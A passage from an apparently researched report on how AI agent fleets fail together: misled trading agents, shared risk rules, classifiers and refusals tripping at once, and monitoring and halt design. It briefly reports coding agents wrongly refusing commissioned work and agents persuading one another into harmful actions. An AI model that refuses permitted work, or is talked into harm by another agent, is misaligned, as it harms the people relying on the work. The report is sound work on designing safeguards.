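The researchers then told the agents, through market commentary, that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. An agent that accepted that a displayed value of $120 was 25% too high would value the share at $96 and sell at $100, when it should have bought. In a market of only AI agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in one of only random traders. With ordinary mixed commentary, every trade by the three models tested had pushed the price in the right direction. With the misleading commentary, that proportion fell to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for the Gemini model.

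This experiment is better evidence about shared information than about similar models. Every agent received the same false commentary in every round and was told to trade on it. People who believed the commentary would have made the same mistake. Each run also used copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have done better.

The agents had limited cash and shares but no stop-losses. Because they all started with the same amounts, they ran into these limits at about the same time. Ross and colleagues think this is the main reason different models behaved similarly in their simulated market. Using models from several companies would not remove this cause, because the limits would stay the same.

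### Wealth-management agents with the same risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) examines this problem by simulating AI agents that manage savings for thousands of clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The underlying returns come from real share prices between 1990 and 2022. Large sales can develop in this simulation.

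1. Share prices become more volatile, and every agent measures the change in the same way.
2. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which works like a VaR limit and makes them sell shares when measured volatility rises above a set level.
3. Three in ten agents have a drawdown rule, which halves a client's shares once the portfolio is 15% below its peak.
4. The sales lower prices. Four times as much selling lowers them about twice as far, and the effect is larger when volatility is high.
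5. The lower prices and higher volatility enter the next day's risk checks and can trip more rules.

Kohli measures how far the agents' trades push the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This loss is 0.62% if the agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% if they manage 5%, and 2.16% if they manage 15%. These losses are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by simulated advisers who have the same opinions but review clients once a month on different days.

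Kohli then tested several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size, instead of one with 80% of users | 0% |
| More personalised advice | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's forecasts | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% |
| Different thresholds and risk settings for each agent | −52% |
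| A cap on the agents' combined daily trading when it is unusually heavy | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trading, different settings and a moderate cap together | −63% |

Using more providers, personalising advice and adding noise all make the agents' opinions vary more. But an agent that changes its opinion usually sells one share to buy another, which hardly affects the market as a whole. A risk rule instead makes the agent sell some of everything. Adding noise also made the agents trade far more, which left clients worse off by the equivalent of up to 2.3% a year.

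The tightest cap reduced extreme losses by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. When combined with the other two measures, the moderate cap applied on only 0.7% of days, because those measures had already spread out most of the selling. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from the combination.

The best remedy depends on which rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme losses by 65% and spreading trades over five days cut them by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown rule, spreading trades cut extreme losses by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, but agents with volatility targets all respond to the same measure of risk.

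Most of this selling looks more like a common-mode trip than a cascade. In a harsher version of the model, in which every agent had a risk rule and the agents managed up to 20% of the market, Kohli estimated a feedback gain of only 0.06, which would make the initial fall about 6% larger. Most agents sold because the whole market had become volatile, and would have sold even if the other agents had not.

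This result also depends on whether buyers stay in the market. In one test, Kohli made each sale move prices further during stress, as if buyers were withdrawing. When the effect was strong enough, one of three simulated markets collapsed, while all three with the combined remedies stayed stable.

Kohli also added the agents to real share prices from past crises. If the agents had managed 10% of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedies. But they would have made the low point of the 2008 crisis about 1.5 points less severe, because they sold early and started to buy again before prices reached the bottom. The risk rules did the most harm in sudden crashes. Each estimate comes from only three runs, and the 2020 estimate with the remedies is especially uncertain.

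The two simulations with risk rules seem to give conflicting results on whether using different language models helps. In Wang and Saxena's market, mixing the three models reduced the large fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, but in Kohli's, using more providers made no difference. This is probably because Wang and Saxena let the language model decide whether to sell, and a third of the agents in the mixture used Luna, which didn't sell. In Kohli's simulation, a fixed rule orders the sale whichever language model the agent uses. Using different models can therefore help only if the models decide whether to sell.

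The simulations' results are more consistent on the effect of selling speed. When each DeepSeek agent split its sale into four orders, the large fall was 11.2% instead of 17.3%.

Kohli's agents follow simple rules rather than running on language models. The study is not fully independent of Ross and colleagues' work because it uses their estimate of how similar language models are. Kohli's model also leaves out professional traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. These traders could soften a fall by buying early, or deepen it by selling first, as some did in 1987.

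### The Bank of England on correlated agents

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He mentioned herding, in which many investors make the same trades, as a possible future risk.

In April 2026 the Bank of England told MPs that it was using simulations to test the risks of AI, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). It was responding to criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

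Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June that agents could amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

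In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch before regulation is in place (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). The simulations offer some support for a kill switch in markets with enough other buyers, since halting agents did much less harm than making them sell. In November Hall warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, amplify volatility and collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

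Neither Breeden's speech nor any of the three simulation studies traces a real market fall to AI agents with similar risk rules. One reason may be that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, as Breeden said in June. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened because, as Kohli notes, data on trading by such agents do not yet exist at scale. Kohli proposes that investment platforms report their agents' combined purchases and sales in a form that conceals individual clients' trades. Supervisors could then see whether the agents were selling together during a fall, but would still need to work out which sales had caused others.

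## Can the safeguards of many AI agents running one model trip together?

Kohli's simulated wealth-management agents sold together mostly because they followed the same rules and watched the same market. AI agents that write software, process invoices or drive cars can share much more. A fleet is a group of agents that run on the same model or safety components, so a mistake in a shared part can reach all of them.

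### What a fleet shares

An agent may carry several safeguards at once.

| Safeguard | What stops the agent | What a fleet usually shares |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines the task | The model's weights, and often its instructions |
| Safety classifier | A second model judges a request or action to be dangerous | The classifier, its updates and the service that runs it |
| Spending or action limit | A counter reaches a set number | The setting, and whatever uses up the allowance |
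| Anomaly halt | Activity differs too much from a normal pattern | The definition of normal, and the input data |
| Suspension by the provider | The company that supplies the model cuts off access | The operator and its rules |

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine how it responds, but they will refuse together only if their inputs are also similar. An agent that answers tax questions won't stop because someone asked another copy about explosives. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies may respond differently even to the same input.

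A shared classifier can stop agents by becoming unavailable, even if it makes no mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a model judges whether each shell command is safe to run. When that model is unavailable, the commands wait, according to one user's post, *claude-opus-4-8 is temporarily unavailable, so auto mode cannot determine the safety* (claudehowto, 2026). The post is evidence of how the safeguard works, but not of how many agents it has stopped.

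Limits can trip together too, although they look more independent because each agent has its own counter. Suppose every agent may spend $20 a day and each task costs $2. If a search service they all use raises its prices and a task then costs $4, every agent stops after five tasks instead of ten.

A provider's rule can affect many customers at once. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, November 2026) reported developers' complaints that Claude Code was blocking even commissioned work. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also blocked some reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to see how it works. Some users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", and an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" (VPNLab, *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, 2026). These reports built up over several weeks,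 and neither case shows a whole fleet of agents stopping at once.

### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Each starts a new task every hour, and its safeguard wrongly stops one task in 1,000. A stopped agent resumes an hour later.

If the mistakes are independent, an average of about one of the 1,000 agents is stopped at any time. No agents are stopped in 37% of hours, and more than five are stopped together only about once in 1,700 hours. If the agents run the same model on the same input and always respond alike, all 1,000 stop together in one hour out of 1,000, or about once every six weeks, and none stops in the other hours.

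| | Independent mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Hours with nobody stopped | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 stop in a given hour | practically zero | 0.1% |

A test that measures only the average error rate can't distinguish the two fleets. Someone who watched the second fleet for a week would probably see no wrong stops and might conclude that its safeguard never makes mistakes.

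Most real fleets would fall somewhere in between. If half of the wrong stops came from shared inputs, all 1,000 agents would still stop together, but once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 1,000. If random variation in the model's answers made each copy refuse a troublesome input only half the time, about 500 agents would stop each time, and such inputs would have to arrive twice as often to produce the same average number of stops.

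Stopping together is sometimes the right outcome. If the shared model has a dangerous flaw, its operator wants every copy to halt, and independent safeguards that caught only some copies would be worse. A mistaken halt may do little harm if the work can wait, but it matters most when other people or machines depend on the work being done on time.

### Three precedents in ordinary software

The Ariane 5 rocket had two units with identical hardware and software to measure its position and movement, one active and one on standby. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down at almost the same time, about 37 seconds after the launch sequence began. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

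The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown to a number that the software could not convert to another format. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from the older Ariane 4, and nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path. The error destroyed the rocket because the specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed at random and that the other unit would still work. This led to the loss of what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead.

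Britain's air traffic system failed in much the same way on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that used the code DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Deauville in France has the same code. The software did not distinguish the two, so it calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it.

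The primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and disconnected too. Both stopped within about 20 seconds. Although they had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, they ran the same software, so the backup protected against a broken machine but not a programming error. The software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination.

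Controllers kept aircraft safe, and the review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, instead of the usual 800 in busy periods. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75–100 million.

The third case came from a faulty update to a safeguard. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells software that watches computers for attacks, sent out new detection rules that used 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file had passed an automatic check because that check was also designed for 21 inputs. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value for the last input. The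 company had not released the new rules in stages.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because many important businesses used the software. This was a pure common-mode trip, since no computer's crash caused another's. It is a less exact precedent for a wrong halt, because a bug stopped the computers rather than a safeguard.

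### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured several kinds of correlation between models, but not how often agents in a working fleet wrongly stop at the same time.

The closest evidence on refusals comes from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models. It found that models in the same family refused similarly across sizes and releases, while models of similar size from different developers could behave very differently. The audit attributes this to post-training, when a developer teaches a model how to respond. A company that uses a small model as backup for a larger one from the same family may therefore get much the same refusals, although two models can refuse equally often without refusing the same requests.

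Agents running one model might refuse the same requests partly because of how the requests are worded. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) cites studies that attribute false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request, to superficial cues in the text. The word "kill" in an instruction to kill a frozen program could be such a cue. If a company put that instruction in the standard instructions for all its agents, they would all encounter it at once.

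Researchers have measured ordinary mistakes more often than safeguard trips. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models, sharing a developer raised this rate by about seven percentage points and sharing an architecture by about eight. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

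Models from different companies can also make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how similarly the models reason. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, so a surprising outcome shifts all the models' errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information.

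These results make correlated refusals plausible, but they aren't enough to estimate a number for the thousand-agent example. An estimate would require running several copies and several models on the same harmless tasks and counting how many stopped on each task.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The best-documented case of a shared safeguard stopping many AI agents happened during a power cut in San Francisco. The outage knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

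Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. This is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken signal. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a sudden spike in requests. The requests backed up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

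A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 600 requests, and the next car waits ten minutes for an answer.

The stoppage began as a common-mode trip, because the cars had the same rule and met the same power cut. It then spread in at least one way, with robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, as a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

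Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The mobile networks had also failed in places, and a car that couldn't reach the staff would have waited even if the queue was short. Investigators would need records of each car's requests and network connection to tell the two causes apart.

There is no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a mistaken refusal or classifier error halted a large fleet of language-model agents at once. Either it hasn't happened, or the companies with the records haven't published them. Outages are easier to find, though they stop agents by cutting off access to the model, not by tripping a safeguard. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes user reports on 3 September 2026 that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all failing.

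### How one stoppage could spread

Suppose a company uses one group of agents to read invoices, another to check them against orders and a third to pay them. A supplier adds a fraud warning to its invoices, and the safety classifier wrongly flags the warning as attempted fraud.

1. The agents reading that supplier's invoices stop.
2. The checking and paying agents don't receive the work they expect, and payments are late.
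3. The program that assigns tasks treats the stop as a passing fault and tries the same invoice again.
4. After another failure it gives the invoice to a different agent, which has the same classifier and also stops.
5. The stopped cases go to human reviewers, who fall behind.
6. The delays create extra work, such as reminders and duplicate invoices, which can stop more agents.

The fourth step can turn one bad invoice into a cascade. If a stopped agent stays off until someone restarts it, each stop passes the invoice to another agent, which also stops, so the feedback gain is one. At 20 seconds per attempt, the invoice would disable 1,000 agents in about five and a half hours. If the agents' mistakes were independent, the second agent would have a 99.9% chance of processing the invoice normally.

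How long reviewers take to clear the cases depends on whether they notice a shared cause. Ten people who each resolve six cases an hour would need almost 17 hours for 1,000 cases, but someone who saw that they all had the same cause might release them with one decision. Finding that cause can be slow, though. In the air traffic failure, engineers took more than four hours to identify the one flight plan responsible.

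| Step | Ordinary software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Several units stop for one reason | Documented: air traffic, Ariane 5 | Documented for Waymo's cars, conjectured for language-model agents |
| Missed handovers | Documented: automatic flight data stopped reaching controllers | Conjectured |
| Retries | Documented: the queue sent the same flight plan again at every reconnection | Conjectured |
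| Work moves to a unit with the same safeguard | Documented: the air traffic backup | Conjectured |
| Overloaded people | Documented: manual entry of flight plans | Documented: Waymo's backlog |
| Delays cause more work or more stops | Documented: airlines often change their plans during disruption, which adds to manual work | Partly documented: cars blocked other cars, but further safety checks are conjectured |

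Each step is plausible for language-model agents, but nobody has documented the full sequence. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, list cascading failures among agents as an open research problem. They also suggest sending uncertain results to people. This could catch mistakes on an ordinary day but would add to the queue in this example.

### Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary study by two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), offers the most detailed mathematical treatment. It covers harm done by agents, such as bad transactions or deleted data, so applying it to agents that wrongly stop is an inference.

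They begin with common exposure. Each agent's harm has an individual part, which varies independently, and a shared part, which strikes the whole fleet with a small probability *p*. The individual parts average out as the fleet grows, but the shared part doesn't, much as with the trading agents' correlated mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee measure the result by expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst cases. For the worst 5%, a very large fleet has:

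expected shortfall = *M* × *p* / 0.05 + *μ*

*M* is the size of the shared shock and *μ* is the average individual harm. The formula holds as long as *p* is no more than 5%. In the paper's example, *M* is 1, *p* is 3% and *μ* is 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. The average harm across all cases is 0.18. Adding agents can't bring the expected shortfall below 0.75, whereas without the shared shock it would fall towards 0.15.

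For the 1,000 agents with fully shared mistakes, *M* is the whole fleet, *p* is 0.1% and *μ* is zero. In the worst 5% of hours, an average of 20 agents, or 2% of the fleet, stop per hour. With independent mistakes, the average is about 3.5 agents. In a fleet of a million, the average would still be 2% of the fleet with shared mistakes, but only about 0.11% with independent ones. Even the 2% figure makes the danger look small, because it averages a few hours in which every agent stops with many in which none do.

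The second part of the model is contagion, in which a compromised agent can affect others through shared tools or passwords. If each agent has links to eight others and the compromise crosses a link 10% of the time, the branching ratio is 0.8. This ratio is the same quantity as the feedback gain, with the same threshold of one. At a ratio of two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet.

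Agents can also persuade one another. Nagaraj and Lee add a second network of messages, in which a compromised agent talks another into a harmful action. If technical links contribute 0.8 and messages 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, although neither network alone would be dangerous. This happens only if a persuaded agent can pass on the technical compromise as well as the message. If it can pass on only the message, the spread depends on the larger of the two numbers, and the outbreak stays small. A wrong halt might spread in a similar way if an agent reads another's warning and stops too.

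Using different models might not remove the shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents copy one another more under stress, a whole fleet can move together even when its members share no model or tools. They call this increase in copying a conjecture. In an earlier experiment they cite, language models followed their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for human professionals, so the models may copy little under ordinary conditions.

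Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers in the study to make the structure clear and did not estimate them from real fleets. They also assume a random network, in which every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked. Real fleets often have a few central agents or tools that many others depend on, which would change the exact threshold.

Their model also treats controls that stop or reverse an agent's actions purely as protection. A company that used it to choose safeguards would count the harm those controls prevent, but not the harm done by stopping 1,000 agents by mistake. Even good incident records might not show whether a shared shock or contagion was responsible, because both can produce the same fleet-wide totals. Nagaraj and Lee think telling them apart would take deliberate changes, for example to which agents can message which others.

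## How should an AI agent's safeguard act when many may trip at once?

A company can't be sure its agents' safeguards will never trip together, but it can decide what each safeguard does when it trips. If the alarm is false, an agent that sets aside one invoice and moves on to the next does much less harm than one that stays off until someone restarts it.

### Five ways to stop

| Action | Task where it is safe | Task where it harms others |
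|---|---|---|
| Refuse one step | A research agent skips a suspicious website and reads the others | A payment agent takes money from one account, then refuses to pay it into the other |
| Pause and keep the work so far | An agent drafting a report waits until morning | A driverless taxi waits in a junction and blocks an ambulance |
| Hand over to a person | A customer-service agent passes an unusual refund to a clerk | Hundreds of agents pass emergency calls to the same two dispatchers |
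| Undo recent work | A coding agent deletes changes that nobody else has used | An agent cancels a drug order after a nurse has given the dose, and a doctor orders it again |
| Shut down | An agent that compiles weekly statistics stops until Monday | An agent that watches patients' alarms overnight stops, and nobody reads them |

Pausing usually leaves the most options open, because the agent can still continue, undo its work or hand it over later. But it has to pause at a point where nothing is half done. The payment agent, for example, should run its safety checks on both accounts before it moves any money.

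When many safeguards trip at once, the ones that hand work to people cause the most trouble, because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of agents that need them. Undoing work can also spread a problem to other agents that have already used that work. What a safeguard does when it trips can matter more than the threshold that trips it. For example, the simulated trading agents did far less harm when they halted at a loss limit than when they sold at it.

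### Limits on removing servers

Large computer services have faced a similar problem for years. A load balancer is a program that spreads incoming requests across many servers. It runs regular health checks and stops sending requests to servers that fail. This protects users from broken servers but moves the load to the remaining ones.

Suppose ten servers share 700 requests a second, and each can handle 100. If the load balancer removes one, the other nine get 78 each. If it removes four, the remaining six get 117 each and start to fail their own health checks.

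Envoy, a widely used load-balancing program, has limits to prevent this. Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* and Envoy's *Panic threshold* give these default values:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Server errors in a row before removal | 5 |
| Largest share of a group that these removals can affect | 10% |
| Time out of service | 30 seconds the first time, 60 the second, and so on up to 5 minutes |
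| Random extra time before return | None |
| Share of available servers below which Envoy ignores their health | 50% |

The last setting matters when other health checks mark many servers as unhealthy. If only four of the ten servers pass, Envoy spreads the 700 requests across all ten. All of them succeed if the checks were wrong, and 280 succeed if the other six servers are down. Sending all 700 to the four that passed would give them 175 each and could bring them down too.

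Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses a similar rule in Route 53, its service for directing users to servers. When every server appears unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy, because an application can fail a health check and still answer its users (AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems*). Engineers call this failing open. Route 53 also requires broad agreement among health checkers before it removes a server, since it counts the server as healthy if more than 18% of them report it healthy (AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*).

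An AWS outage on 20 October 2025 showed the need for such limits. A fault had disrupted services in northern Virginia overnight, and network settings were reaching new servers late. The health-checking system started using some of these servers before their settings arrived, so checks failed on healthy equipment. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the results alternated between failing and passing, and equipment kept going in and out of service. The extra load slowed the health-checking system and triggered automatic switches away from whole groups of data centres, which left some applications without enough capacity.

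Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the errors. This is unusually direct evidence that this safeguard was causing the errors. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

### Updating and restarting in stages

A staged update reaches a few machines first, so a fault shows up before it can affect the rest. But operators need to stage the data a program reads as well as the program itself. CrowdStrike did not stage its faulty detection rules in 2024, and Google had a similar failure a year later.

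Google's cloud service checks that each request has permission and is within the customer's limits. On 29 May 2025 Google began installing new code for these checks region by region. The code contained an error, but it caused no failures at first because no policy used the faulty part. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, which spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking program in every region. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprints Google's report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

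Google had built in an off switch for the new code and finished applying it within 40 minutes. But in its larger regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m., more than seven hours after the crash.

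Google said the program lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait a random time before it tries again and raises the maximum wait after every failure. If 200 agents restart in the same second, a database gets 200 requests at once, but it gets only three or four a second if each agent first waits a random time of up to a minute. Envoy can add a random delay when servers return, but the delay is zero by default, so operators have to set it.

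Google planned to add backoff, spread policy data gradually and make the checks fail open. Failing open keeps customers' services running when a check crashes, but it also lets through requests that the check would have refused.

A backup also needs enough spare capacity for the work it receives. On 20 October 2026, one of the separate zones that make up Google's London region lost power. Automatic systems moved its work to neighbouring zones, which ran short of capacity, and errors spread across the region (Google Cloud (2026)). Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., but engineers waited until 11:45, when enough storage had recovered, before gradually letting traffic back in.

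### A fleet that processes hospital orders

Suppose a hospital group has 200 agents that check drug orders and pass them to the pharmacy. They process 6,000 orders an hour in total, and each agent can handle 60. About 2% of the orders are for fentanyl, a strong painkiller used in surgery that is also sold illegally. The agents share a safety classifier that flags about one order an hour. Then an update meant to catch drug dealing makes it flag the word "fentanyl".

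With independent halts, each agent shuts down when the classifier flags an order and stays off until someone restarts it. The other agents take over its remaining work. The fleet receives 120 fentanyl orders an hour, so it loses about 120 agents an hour. After 50 minutes only 100 agents are left, all working at full capacity. An hour later, the classifier has flagged only about 170 orders in total, but about 30 agents are left and some 2,500 orders are waiting, nearly all for other drugs.

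With graded halts, an agent holds only the flagged orders for a pharmacist and processes the rest. About 120 orders are flagged an hour, and two pharmacists who take two minutes per order can clear 60, so the queue grows by about 60 an hour.

A fleet-level check counts flags across all the agents and looks for what the flagged orders have in common. Suppose it alerts an engineer after five flags in ten minutes. At the rate before the update, that would happen by chance about once in four years. After the update, it happens within about three minutes, and the alert shows that all five orders name the same drug. If the engineer confirms the mistake and restores the old classifier within 15 minutes of the update, the agents will have set aside about 30 orders. The pharmacists will have cleared half of them by then and can finish the rest in another 15 minutes.

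| After 110 minutes | Agents working | Flagged orders waiting | Other orders waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent halts | 30 | 60 | about 2,500 |
| Graded halts | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| Graded halts and a fleet-level check | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Even the best result delays some fentanyl orders by about 15 minutes, which is too long for a patient in surgery. Hospital staff would still need a way to order urgent drugs without the agents.

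A staged update would have limited the delays further. If the hospital had given the new classifier to ten agents first, those ten would have flagged about six fentanyl orders in an hour, enough to reveal the fault before the classifier reached the other 190.

### What if the danger is real?

Suppose instead that a database error has changed fentanyl doses from micrograms to milligrams, making each dose a thousand times too large. The classifier would again flag 120 orders an hour, all for the same drug, but this time the flags would be correct. A system that ignored its safeguards whenever many tripped at once could kill patients.

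Load balancers can fail open, sending requests to all servers when too few are healthy, because a wrong guess usually results in just a failed request. But Envoy also lets operators send requests to no servers in that situation. Its documentation suggests this for services that tend to fail completely, because it reduces their load sooner.

The hospital must decide separately whether the agents keep working and whether the flagged orders go through. A fleet-level check can safely keep the agents working on other orders, but it should never release a flagged order by itself. With graded halts, a pharmacist sees each flagged order whether the alarm is true or false. A limit on removals must also keep the two decisions separate. If the hospital allowed no more than 10% of its agents to stop at once, the other 180 would keep working, but they would still have to refuse flagged orders.

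To test whether the classifier or the orders changed, the engineer can also run the new classifier on last week's orders, which pharmacists have already approved. If it flags those too, the change is probably in the classifier. If the old classifier also flags today's orders, the orders have probably changed. The new classifier's flags on last week's orders could still be correct, since everyone may have missed a danger, so a pharmacist should examine some of the orders before the engineer restores the old version.

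The objection is harder to answer when the agents themselves may be unsafe. If malicious text in one order could take control of any agent that read it, letting the agents continue with other orders would be reckless, and the hospital would need to stop the whole fleet and have staff process orders by hand. Graded halts are suitable only when there is good reason to think the danger is confined to the flagged work.

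### Acts that nobody can undo

A halt helps only if it comes before the harm. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a race between an agent drifting towards a limit and monitors that check it at regular intervals. The average time to detect the drift is:

delay = Δ × [½ + ln(1/α) / *D*]

Δ is the time between checks, α is the accepted false-alarm level, and *D* measures how much each check reveals. In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent would pass its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. With α at 0.001 and *D* at 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds if checks run every tenth of a second, but more than 17 minutes if they run every 30 seconds. Stopping the agent takes another 0.05 seconds. The checks have to be less than about 0.6 seconds apart for the average response to come in time.

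They treat an irreversible act, such as sending a payment, as instantaneous. If such acts happen at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period *T* is:

probability = 1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

An agent that makes one such mistake every 1,000 days on average has a 31% chance of making at least one in a year. Monitors don't lower that chance, because they detect the mistake only after it has happened. Preventing the mistake requires acting earlier, for example by removing the agent's ability to make payments. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms, for the same reason, block oversized orders before they reach the exchange.

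This result assumes that the act takes no time and that controls on the running agent do not affect how often the act happens. The first assumption often fails in practice. For example, a drug order passes through a pharmacy before the patient gets the dose. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a delay gives monitors a chance to intervene, but they count building in the delay as prevention, which makes their conclusion partly a matter of definition. A five-minute hold on orders prevents nothing unless someone or something checks the orders during the hold.

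The second part is too strong if an agent shows signs of trouble first. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent, which commits an irreversible act ten hours later on average. If the act is equally likely at any moment and monitors stop the agent within an hour, they prevent the act about 90% of the time. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations can't test this assumption, because they generate irreversible acts independently of the controls.

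Their argument is still a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone for acts that come without warning. But removing an action can also cause irreversible harm, as it would if patients couldn't get fentanyl. A fixed dose limit that the agents cannot exceed is better prevention here. It would block a thousandfold overdose even if the classifier missed it, without affecting ordinary orders.

Adding monitors helps less if the same error can mislead all of them. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, extra monitors that read the same log add little information, because the log itself may be false. The hospital's fleet-level check should therefore read the orders themselves as well as the classifier's verdicts.

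### Tests on AI agents

Simulated trading agents provide the most direct tests of these ideas. Wang and Saxena tested halts at a loss limit and a freeze on all agents' orders, while Kohli used simpler, rule-based agents to test a cap on combined trading. Waymo's staged recovery after the San Francisco power cut is a real case, but we can't tell from one emergency how much the staging helped. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations involve no real agents.

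The case for using removal caps, fail-open checks, staged updates and random restart times in fleets of AI agents rests mainly on analogy with ordinary servers. The analogy is strongest for staged updates and random restart times, since agents also run on servers and share databases. It is weaker for removal caps and fail-open checks, because a stopped agent may leave a half-finished task that another agent can't easily continue, whereas one server can usually take over another's requests.

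The hospital figures are arithmetic, not test results. A hospital could test the design on made-up orders by giving the agents a classifier with a known fault and counting how many orders they delayed. The test would also need some truly dangerous orders, to see whether any got through.
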